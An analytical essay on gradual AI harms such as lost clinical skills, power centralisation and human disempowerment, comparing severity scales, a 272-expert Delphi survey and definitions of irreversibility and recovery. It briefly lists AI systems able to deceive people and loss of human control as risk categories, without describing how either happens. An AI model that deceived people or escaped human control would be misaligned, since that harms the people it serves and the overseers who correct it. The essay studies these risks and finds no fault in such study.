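# Gradual AI harms short of extinction: how severe they are and whether civilisation could recover

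## What gradual AI harms are and what counts as catastrophe

Gradual AI harms build up over years through many small changes, and no single event causes them. They include the loss of skills that people stop practising, the weakening of institutions, the concentration of power in a few hands and a decline in human control over important decisions. These harms kill few people directly. Researchers disagree about how serious they could become and whether a society could recover from them.

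Medical diagnosis offers a small, measured example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after working with it for three months. One three-month study is weak evidence about a whole profession, but the effect could plausibly spread. Suppose hospitals come to rely on AI for most scans, need fewer trainees, and stop teaching them to read scans unaided. Over the next twenty years, the older specialists retire. Each hospital's decision may be sensible, since patients get faster and perhaps better diagnoses, and no single event would make the news. By the end, few people could do the work if the systems failed, or tell if a system had begun to make mistakes.

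A sudden harm is easier to notice than a gradual one. In the WannaCry attack of 2017, malicious software locked computers across Britain's National Health Service. The cost was eventually put at £92 million, a figure that *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites to give a sense of what AI-assisted cyberattacks might cost. Staff knew almost at once that something was wrong and what getting back to normal would mean, but nothing comparable alerts people when a training programme shrinks a little every year.

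Much of the record-keeping on AI harm focuses on events like WannaCry. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a risk survey with contributors from companies and research institutes in many countries, defines an AI incident as an event with consequences such as physical injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. A gradual harm, such as a twenty-year fall in the number of doctors who can read a scan, would probably never enter an incident database.

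### Misuse, accidents and systemic effects

People often sort AI harms by their cause. In misuse, somebody uses AI to do harm, for instance by writing malware or faking a politician's voice. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian.

For some years, most discussion of AI risk recognised only these two kinds. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this misses a great deal, because both kinds cover only the last step in the causal chain, either a person misusing the technology or a system malfunctioning. They drew a comparison with the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this pressure helped to start the First World War and to widen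 it. If that reading is right, the railways helped cause enormous damage while running as their builders intended and without anyone misusing them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such harms structural, though the more usual word now is systemic.

They tell the kinds apart by imagining a change in the conduct of one person or organisation. Stopping a malicious user or making an engineer more careful lowers the risk of misuse or accident, but a change by one actor leaves the risk of a systemic harm roughly where it was. The hospital example is systemic because one hospital that kept training its doctors the old way would bear the whole cost and barely change the national supply of skilled people. Most gradual harms are systemic for the same reason. Bales makes the general point that the damage emerges from the actions of many agents and from diffuse changes, rather than from an acute event.

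Recent surveys keep the third category, with similar contents. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and count effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) replaces accidents with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with what people wanted. Its slow systemic harms include mass unemployment, concentrated power, the erosion of shared knowledge, "enfeeblement" through dependence on AI, and the freezing of present-day values.

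Gradual and systemic harms overlap only partly. Some systemic harms would arrive suddenly. If AI made it possible to track a rival's missile submarines, nuclear powers might fear losing their ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. Some harms from misuse also build slowly. Most people would consider it misuse for a government to identify protesters with facial recognition, and when this continues for years, its effect on the public's willingness to protest accumulates.

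The categories can also mislead about causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they worried that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The death was an accident by any ordinary standard, but commercial pressure had a lot to do with it. Grey and Segerie report that many of the more than 1,600 documented AI risks in one analysis fit no single category. The division is most useful as a guide to where to look for causes and remedies, and it doesn't measure how bad a harm is.

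### How widely people use AI in late 2026

A technology has slow effects on society only if many people use it for a long time in important work. AI now meets the first condition in much of the world. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, cited by the World Internet Conference, nearly nine in ten respondents across 97 countries said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. An organisation could meet that standard while using AI very little. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people used the leading systems weekly at the start of 2026. Use varied widely by country. Over half of working-age people used AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but probably fewer than one in ten did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

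Earlier chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text, but AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps using other software, can now do whole pieces of work. The evaluation organisation METR measures this by how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports a figure of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on tasks that are largely software, compared with about an hour in March 2025. For gradual harm, the move from giving advice to doing the work matters more than the exact figure, because people who ask a machine for advice still do the job and keep some practice at it, which they may lose if they hand the job over.

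The social effects measured so far are modest. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment. Several other studies found that employment has fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. The first years of the hospital story would look roughly like this, although a hiring slump with other causes could produce a similar pattern. The World Internet Conference ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the more pressing problems today, and describes structural effects as accumulating gradually in areas such as employment and education.

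### What counts as catastrophe

Fewer junior jobs and a decline in clinicians' skills are far from catastrophic. Whether harms like these could ever amount to a catastrophe depends partly on what the word means, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between several meanings.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* graded risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, while a terminal harm kills or irreversibly cripples its victims. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* kept the core of this definition, extended the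 scale of scope to cover future generations, and described ways humanity could permanently lose its potential without dying out. Humanity might, for example, collapse and never rebuild, or reach very advanced technology in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".

Four terms cover the ground:

- A global catastrophe does serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The wording is loose on purpose. Some writers add a number, and Grey and Segerie set theirs at about a tenth of the world's population affected.
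- Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, technology and economic capacity that sustain a civilisation, while people survive. Roman (2023) looks for it in the disappearance or steep decline of signs of social complexity, among them trade, coordination between groups and a single political unit that holds a large territory together.
- An existential catastrophe is the destruction, or the permanent and drastic reduction, of humanity's long-term potential.
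- Extinction means that no living humans remain. (Bostrom's own usage is a little different, since he counts any intelligent descendants of ours as part of humanity.)

The first item on this list does not necessarily lead to the second. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe that killed between 50 and 100 million people, but civilisation did not collapse. Bostrom notes that the pandemic and both world wars scarcely show on a graph of world population.

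A collapse of civilisation need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013) gives the example of a nuclear war that causes a complete breakdown of global civilisation. He thinks one might expect the survivors' descendants to rebuild eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not. He seems right to put the burden of argument there, though this leaves open how strong the presumption of recovery is.

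An existential catastrophe can leave billions of people alive. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes the case of a repressive world government that is stable enough never to fall. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) calls such cases "unrecoverable dystopia" and lists them beside extinction and unrecoverable collapse as one of three ways to become locked into a bad future. Civilisation does not collapse on the way to such a dystopia, and its power stations and ministries may work very well.

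An existential catastrophe may also be slow. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects passages in which Ord allows for this. He dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, which could come long before the worst effects. He also compares a civilisation that permanently gives up technological progress to parents who choose not to educate their child. The loss may be enormous even though nobody suffers at the time.

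The word "potential" makes the definition hard to apply to slow cases. Ord says that the greater part of it must be gone, but deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether a definition should refer instead to the expected value of the future. The choice would hardly matter for an asteroid strike, but a gradual loss passes through every degree between none and total, so people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the catastrophe had happened yet.

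### Three endpoints

For AI in particular, three permanent outcomes cover most of what people fear. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define them as follows:

- Extinction: every living member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared.
- Permanent collapse: humanity has lost for good the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, although people may still be alive.
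- Permanent disempowerment: humanity has lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, along with any realistic means of getting it back.

These can overlap, but each needs its own argument. For instance, evidence that AI could wreck an economy does not show that the economy would never recover, let alone that everyone would die.

Permanent disempowerment is the most direct endpoint of gradual harm because it can happen without a disaster. In the sequence Sienicki and Sienicki describe, people transfer important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose the ability to affect those decisions, and eventually lose the means of reversing the arrangement. This outcome overlaps with Ord's dystopia but is not the same, since a disempowered population might remain prosperous and comfortable under rules it can no longer change. Delegation alone does not permanently disempower a society. A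 health service that depends on AI for diagnosis is far from that endpoint while it can still retrain doctors or change supplier, and while voters can force it to do either. Permanent collapse is harder to reach gradually, though Bales and others think that separate harms might reinforce one another until they did comparable damage.

We can ask of any gradual harm how bad it is and whether people could recover from it. Bostrom's original scale partly merged these questions, since "terminal" covered both killing people and crippling them irreversibly. One of his examples shows why they are better kept apart. He classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, while calling it extremely horrible. A day of life would be just as terrible if the same regime were global and permanent, but the regime would then be an existential catastrophe because people could not recover from it.

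This distinction affects how to respond to a harm. The World Internet Conference recommends steady monitoring and early adjustment for harms that accumulate slowly. It reserves stricter measures, such as testing before deployment and keeping the option of shutdown, for consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse. Some harms may be both slow and hard to reverse, and monitoring them helps only while someone can still act on the findings. In the hospital example, patients might be healthier than ever in the year the last specialist able to read a scan unaided retires. The losses so far would look slight, but recovery would mean rebuilding a skill with nobody left to teach it.

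## How the severity of AI harms is graded

People usually grade a harm by how many people it affects and how badly. Investigators can establish both within weeks of an explosion. Both are harder to establish when a health service slowly stops teaching doctors to read scans, because its patients may be no worse off for years. Researchers and governments have built several scales for AI harm, but most work better for sudden events than for slow changes.

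### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom classified harms by scope and severity. Scope has five levels: a single person, a local group, the whole world, many future generations ("trans-generational") and nearly all future generations ("pan-generational"). Severity has three. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, an endurable harm does significant damage without completely ruining people's quality of life, and a crushing harm kills people or drastically and permanently reduces their quality of life. For a single person, Bostrom's examples are, respectively, the loss of one hair, the theft of a car and a fatal car crash. An existential catastrophe is both pan-generational and crushing.

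If AI-written junk mail wasted a few seconds a day for everyone in the world, the harm would be global and imperceptible. A decade in which AI kept young people out of office work in most countries, followed by a recovery, would be global and endurable. Permanent disempowerment would be pan-generational and presumably crushing.

Human disempowerment is only presumably "crushing", because Bostrom describes severity in terms of quality of life, and a disempowered population might live very comfortably. To call its condition crushing, we have to treat self-government as a large part of a good life or rely on his broader idea of lost potential. Someone who thinks comfort is most of what matters could accept all the same facts about such a future and grade it as much milder.

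Gradual harms also move across the grid as they grow. The loss of scan-reading skill might begin as a local, imperceptible harm and become a national, serious one thirty years later, so graders have to choose between rating the damage so far and rating the damage they expect. The label "imperceptible" is also awkward because it conflates the size of a loss with how easily people notice it. For example, a profession could lose most of its unaided skill without any patient noticing.

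### The moral objection to "endurable"

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but it counts as an endurable harm because humanity as a whole recovered. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom described even the worst disasters of this kind as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

Many readers find it offensive to call the 1918 pandemic endurable, since the people it killed did not endure it. They argue that the word reflects the point of view of the survivors, or of the species, and treats the victims' suffering as a minor part of a long history. A government that thought this way might tolerate a famine on the grounds that civilisation would recover.

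Bostrom's defenders can reply that he is ranking only what humanity loses over the long term, and that the grid separately classes each death in 1918 as crushing on the personal scale. On this reading, "endurable" is a forecast that humanity will recover, and it does not imply that the harm is minor or that anyone should put up with it.

This seems a good defence of the grid as a classification, but it is a weaker defence of using the grid to guide spending. Bostrom does use it that way in his 2013 paper, where he argues that preventing existential catastrophe should be a global priority. Money spent on the far future is not available to people suffering now. Mass unemployment caused by AI, for example, might be fully recoverable and still be the worst thing that happens to a whole generation. Anyone who uses the grid to set priorities therefore needs a separate measure for present suffering.

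### The five-level scale

Bostrom gives no numbers, so two people can agree on his definitions and still place the same event differently. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a more concrete framework for describing AI harm in 2023. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland combined it with severity scales by the researcher Simon Mylius. The result, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues present in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has five levels and covers ten areas of harm. Four of the areas are enough to show how it works:

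| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a brief local disruption | None, or minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant local disruption, such as a city-wide power cut | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
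| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Regional disruption, such as hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional to national collapse, such as a nationwide internet blackout | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Continental to global collapse, such as several countries without power | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

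The other six areas are property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights and privacy. When an event could do several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, tells users to grade it at the highest level any of them reaches. Harms in different areas are never added together, so an event that does substantial damage in all ten areas gets the same grade as an event that does substantial damage in one.

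The financial levels leave a gap, so a loss of $50 billion has no grade. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion. After testing the scale with six experts, they found this too low, because some estimates already put the yearly damage from existing risks above it. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but didn't add a level to fill the gap, because they thought it would burden the experts for little gain.

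The scale accounts for reversibility in some areas but not in others. In the environmental column, the levels range from "minor, reversible damage" to irreversible loss of habitat at level 4. In the column for democratic norms, the top level includes lock-in, a state that sustains itself and resists correction. The financial column doesn't consider reversibility, so a loss of $100 billion gets the same grade whether the economy recovers from it in a year or never does.

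### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI on this scale, and they published the results in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

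For each risk, an expert spread 100 points across the five levels to show how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept this description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

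The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI able to deceive people or design weapons, for example) | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
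| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five did, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

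The mean severity scores are almost identical, although the chances of catastrophe are far apart, because of how the researchers calculate the mean. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of an imaginary risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number (1 to 5) by its probability and adding the results gives a mean score of 2.55. This calculation treats every step between levels as equal, though each step multiplies the money at stake by about a hundred or more. In dollars, the 5% chance of catastrophe would add at least $5 billion to the expected loss, while the 15% chance of severe harm would add at most $1.5 billion. The mean score is a reasonable guide to what experts think will typically happen, but a poor guide to expected losses, most of which come from the top level.

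### Results for the slow harms

Four of the 24 risks are mostly gradual, and the experts did not treat them alike.

Power centralisation, the concentration of power and resources in the hands of those who control AI, ranked near the top on every measure. Mitigations lowered the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about ten points, to 7%, but lowered the chance from power centralisation by only seven, to 11%. One expert attributed the smaller drop to the fact that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits and so strengthen their position further. Inequality and unemployment was also at 11% with mitigations, making it one of the five risks still above 10%.

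Overreliance, meaning too much trust in AI or dependence on it, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all participants named the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be drawn to vivid risks outside their own field, or may care about things that the severity scale does not fully measure. The comments lend some support to the second explanation. One expert who chose overreliance wrote that it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and would be extremely hard to reverse once institutions had come to depend on it. Experts had no way to record this concern about reversibility for most of the ten areas.

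The panel put the chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency at 5% or more, even with mitigations. This risk covers delegating key decisions to AI and the loss of control that may follow. One expert put the figure at 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, because cheap and practical measures seldom address gradual disempowerment or the freezing of values. Another chose this risk as a top concern but suspected that the worst outcomes might be preventable only in the next five years. On that view, much of the damage would come after the chance to prevent it had passed, so a question about harm by 2030 would leave out much of what worried this expert.

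### What the percentages mean

All of these percentages are averages of what experts believe, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as calibrated frequencies. The intervals also reflect only the experts' beliefs, because the researchers obtained them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the panel's own answers and seeing how much the average moves. Even a narrow interval would show only that the average was stable, and a stable average can be wrong. These intervals are wide and overlap heavily. The one for power centralisation covers almost the whole of the one for dangerous capabilities, so the order of the top few risks may mean very little.

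The figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 invited people whom the researchers could track, 163 took part. Earlier research also found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those are hard to compare because the tournaments used a far higher threshold for catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths rather than 1 million.

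Adding the figures together would also be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The researchers did not ask experts to estimate this combined chance, and they point out that the catastrophes are probably correlated. For example, a race between developers could make most of the other risks worse at once. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article from MIT's business school, that the team is not predicting that these things will definitely happen. He describes them as the risks that experts think deserve attention now.

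News reports have sometimes presented the results as forecasts of deaths. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But an expert could give 20 points to the catastrophic level while thinking mainly of financial losses, and that forecast could come true without any deaths.

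### How much the top level covers

The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year, so a loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of one year's output. That would be terrible for one city or a small country but very small for the world as a whole. It is hard to see why such a loss should share a grade with a threat to humanity's existence.

The thresholds for deaths and financial losses are inconsistent. A harm becomes severe at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million per death. It becomes catastrophic at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation has valued a life at roughly $13 million when deciding which safety measures are worth their cost. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $13 trillion, 130 times the financial loss with the same grade.

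Authoritarian lock-in widens the range of the top level further. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Combined with the Department's figure, that would make lock-in over ten thousand times as bad as the smallest loss in the same level. That ratio isn't reliable, but it gives some idea of how wide a range of harm "catastrophic" covers here.

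The infrastructure column has a similar problem with duration. Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day in April 2025, and the grid was running again by the next morning. AI did not cause the blackout, but a literal reading of the scale would rate it as catastrophic, because the scale's example of a catastrophic failure is several countries without power. That would put the blackout at the same level as the permanent end of democracy, though hardly anyone would consider the two equally severe.

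Some comments suggest that the experts read the financial thresholds differently. Comments on both cyberattacks and scams gave $20 billion a year as the start of the catastrophic level, a fifth of the figure on the scale. Another expert asked whether harm should mean the absolute damage or the difference from a world without AI. This choice matters a great deal for jobs. One panellist, quoted by PPC Land in *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, thought the question badly flawed because substantial harm had already happened. If 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lost a year's work to AI, the panellist argued, the damage would pass $1 million even if everyone else gained.

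The sum actually comes to $10 million. At $50,000 each, two million lost years of work would cost $100 billion. If AI kept 400,000 people around the world out of work for five years, roughly one worker in nine thousand, that alone would count as a catastrophe. If the panel had added up gross losses this way, it would probably have put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment far above 11%. Most of the experts must have had something else in mind, perhaps net losses or a visible economic collapse, but the published average doesn't show which. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security harms than for gradual social and economic change, and that this could have skewed the estimates.

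### Rating incidents one at a time

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a version of the same scale to events that have already happened. It uses a language model to rate the harm in reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a case. Its version of the scale adds three areas to the original ten: psychological harm, "epistemic harm" and child sexual exploitation. The language model agrees with expert raters about as well as two experts agree with each other, so its ratings may be fairly good.

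The tracker rates incidents one by one, so it does not capture harms that build up over many events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives the displacement of workers as an example. Similarly, if AI errors cost a thousand small firms $9,000 each, every loss would be negligible on the scale, but the $9 million total would be substantial.

The Delphi study avoids this problem because its experts rated the total harm from a risk over five years. A slow harm could therefore rank high in the expert survey and be almost absent from the incident record without either source being wrong, which matters when people quote the two together.

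### Grading a blackout and a lost skill

For example, a fault in the AI software that balances an electricity network might cut power to four cities for three days, killing sixty people and costing businesses $2 billion. On the five-level scale, the deaths count as substantial. The financial loss counts as severe, as does the damage to infrastructure, because several cities lose power. The event as a whole takes the highest of these levels, so it is graded severe. Two people grading it separately would very likely agree.

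A country's hospitals might hand over the reading of scans to AI over twenty years, until no doctor there could do it unaided. If the systems were better than the doctors had been, nobody would die as a result. Infrastructure, elections and privacy would also be unaffected, so the harm would be negligible by all of these measures.

The financial grade depends on what we count. If we count only the hospitals, which save money, the harm is at the bottom of the scale. But if we follow the graphic designer argument, 2,000 junior doctors who each miss a year's work at $50,000 lose $100 million between them, and the harm is severe, one step from the top. Neither grade reflects whether a doctor can still read a scan, because none of the ten areas covers skill or knowledge.

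Suppose an update then introduces an error, and the systems begin to miss one kind of tumour. With no doctor able to check the results, the error lasts for two years and 3,000 people die. The scale now clearly rates the harm as severe, which is right for those deaths. But a country that had kept its specialists and suffered 3,000 deaths in some other way would get the same rating, even though it could turn to its own doctors immediately. The first country would have to train a new generation of specialists with nobody to teach them.

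The scale compares kinds of damage that are already visible reasonably well, and its users have to state their thresholds. It is poor at measuring the loss of a society's ability to cope with later damage, because most of that loss could happen before there were any deaths or financial costs to record. A five-year window makes this worse because it covers only a quarter of the time this example takes, perhaps the quarter in which hospitals are only cutting their training budgets.

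### Severity and irreversibility in official documents

Official definitions differ in how much harm they require and in how they treat reversibility. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage. On the MIT scale, harm of that size would be substantial or severe. The law requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it excludes gradual harms, however large they grow.

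The European Union grades severity by description. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which covers large-scale effects of the most capable models on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. (AI risk researchers use "systemic" in a different sense.) The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 to help companies comply, lists features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. One is that the harm would be permanent, or would last and take extraordinary effort or resources to undo.

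The Code comes closer than the MIT scale to treating reversibility as a separate question. It also covers changes that people could undo only at enormous cost, which may be more common than permanent ones. But the Code treats a risk as more serious if it can materialise faster than people can respond, so a slow loss of medical skill would meet its description of reversibility but not of speed. Such a loss would also fall outside the four risks that every company following the Code has to assess, which are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company could still identify it as a further risk to society. The Code sets no common scale of severity, so the company would choose its own levels and explain why it considered a given level acceptable.

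Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also grade severity in words. They define loss of control partly by reversibility, as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They say that such scenarios vary in severity, and that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. An event could therefore count as loss of control because it was hard to undo, however much damage it did. They give no threshold at which AI's effects on jobs or human autonomy would become severe or irreversible.

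The EU's incident-reporting rules take irreversibility into account when setting deadlines. Under the Code, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with ten days for involvement in a person's death. The deadline is counted from the day the company learns of its model's involvement, which would be hard to identify for a skill that disappears over twenty years.

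## What makes a harm recoverable or permanent

A disaster can be enormous and still be over within a generation, while a small loss can last for ever. Discussions of AI risk often run together four properties of a loss:

- Its size: how many people it affects, and how badly.
- Its duration: how long they go without the thing they lost.
- Its reversibility: whether anyone could undo it, and with how much effort.
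- Its effect on recovery capacity: whether it damages the people, knowledge, resources, institutions or freedom to act that a society needs in order to undo other losses.

Some imaginary cases show how far these can come apart:

| Loss | Size | Duration | Can people undo it? | Effect on other recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A three-day power cut in four cities | Billions of dollars | Days | Yes, by repairing the grid | Slight once the power returns |
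| The sixty deaths it causes | Total for the victims | Permanent | No | Almost none |
| Ten years with few junior jobs | Large for one generation | A decade or more | Partly | Fewer experienced workers later on |
| No doctor left who can read a scan unaided | Slight while the AI works | Decades | Yes, slowly | Nobody can check the AI or take over from it |

The sixty deaths are permanent, but the cities would recover from them, as whole countries have recovered from wars. Recovery here refers to what a society can do, and it doesn't make up for what the victims lost. The loss of the doctors' skill matters mainly because of its effect on later disasters, and a determined government could reverse that loss.

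How long a harm lasts is a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. A health service with good AI has little reason to train doctors to work without it, so that skill might be missing for fifty years, even though the service could have started rebuilding it in any of those years.

### Irreversible on what time scale?

Climate scientists define irreversibility by how long recovery would take, because an ice sheet that would need thousands of years to regrow is gone for most practical purposes. The World (2014), a radio programme, quoted a definition from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) under which a change was irreversible if natural recovery would take significantly longer than the change itself had taken. A later IPCC glossary instead compares the recovery time with "the time scale of interest".

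The older comparison gives odd results for AI harms. A power cut that happens in a second and takes three days to repair would be irreversible, while a skill that disappears over twenty years and takes another twenty to rebuild would not. The newer wording avoids this, but it requires choosing a time scale. If it takes fifteen years to train new specialists, their loss is irreversible for a patient who falls ill this year and for a minister with four years in office, but not for the country. Both definitions also count only recovery through natural processes. This works for glaciers, but people have to rebuild skills and parliaments, so anyone judging whether a social loss is irreversible has to specify how much effort people would make and how long they would have.

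In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of these concepts and found that about three-quarters gave no definition. They identified two senses of irreversibility. A change is irreversible in the relative sense if people cannot reverse it within some period that matters to them, and in the categorical sense if it cannot be reversed at all, as when a species dies out. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Someone who calls an AI harm irreversible could mean any of these, and the claim is much easier to support for a political horizon than for an ethical one.

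### Recovery of what?

Population, economic output, technology, political freedom and moral norms can all decline in a disaster, and they may not recover together. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) plots some attribute of civilisation against time, but leaves the vertical axis unlabelled because people with different ethical views would measure different things. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being has to track both population and quality of life. Someone who cares about average well-being can mostly ignore population, and someone concerned with the worst off has to look at inequality. People also disagree about whether contented people who live under a deception have lost anything, which would matter a great deal in judging a comfortable society under AI control.

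Survivors of a catastrophe might regain farming but not industry. For each, Baum and colleagues sketch curves showing the chances that survivors never lose it, lose it and regain it, or lose it permanently. They think survivors who lost agriculture would probably regain it eventually, but they tentatively put the chances of regaining industry and of never regaining it at about the same level. They drew the curves by hand to stress their uncertainty, and they had mainly sudden catastrophes in mind. Still, the curves are consistent with a future in which people farm well, raise families and live in peace for thousands of years without ever building another power station. Whether such a society has recovered depends on whether recovery is judged by food production or by technology.

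Whether a country has recovered can also depend on whether recovery is judged by output or by freedom. Czechoslovakia was a democracy before the German occupation. Its industry had returned to about its pre-war output by the end of the 1940s, but after the Communist takeover of 1948 its citizens had no free election until 1990.

Moral norms are the hardest recovery target to use. People who have lost a technology usually know they lack it and want it back, but people who have stopped believing in free speech or the equal worth of strangers may see no loss, and then nobody will try to restore those beliefs. It is also unclear whether they should restore exactly what earlier generations believed, since some changes in norms are improvements. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid part of this problem by asking whether people can preserve or regain enough capacity for a viable future, without requiring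 them to recreate present-day institutions. Someone still has to decide how much capacity is enough.

Even a full return to former wealth may be the wrong target. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* argues that the important question is whether civilisation eventually reaches the future we want, which may take several collapses and rebuildings. Each rebuilding could use up resources such as coal and phosphorus, so a society might regain its wealth and still have worse prospects after the next collapse. Many readers will not share the essay's goal of settling other stars, but the point also applies to more modest goals, because a country that uses up its last reserves to recover has less to recover with next time.

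### Survival, capacity and agency

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the condition of humanity by three attributes: biological survival, civilisational capacity (the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that sustain a civilisation) and human agency. They define agency as people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. People can have agency without supervising every decision or understanding every machine. Permanent loss of survival corresponds to extinction, permanent loss of capacity to permanent collapse, and permanent loss of agency to permanent disempowerment.

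The three attributes have no common unit, and even a full description of them would leave out the prospects for recovery. Two countries might have equally ruined power grids, but only the one that still had its engineers might be able to rebuild. For each endpoint, Sienicki and Sienicki therefore add a separate probability, Q, that humanity will avoid it given some hazardous process. Humanity avoids permanent collapse either by keeping enough capacity throughout or by losing it and later restoring it. Extinction can't be reversed, so people can only prevent it.

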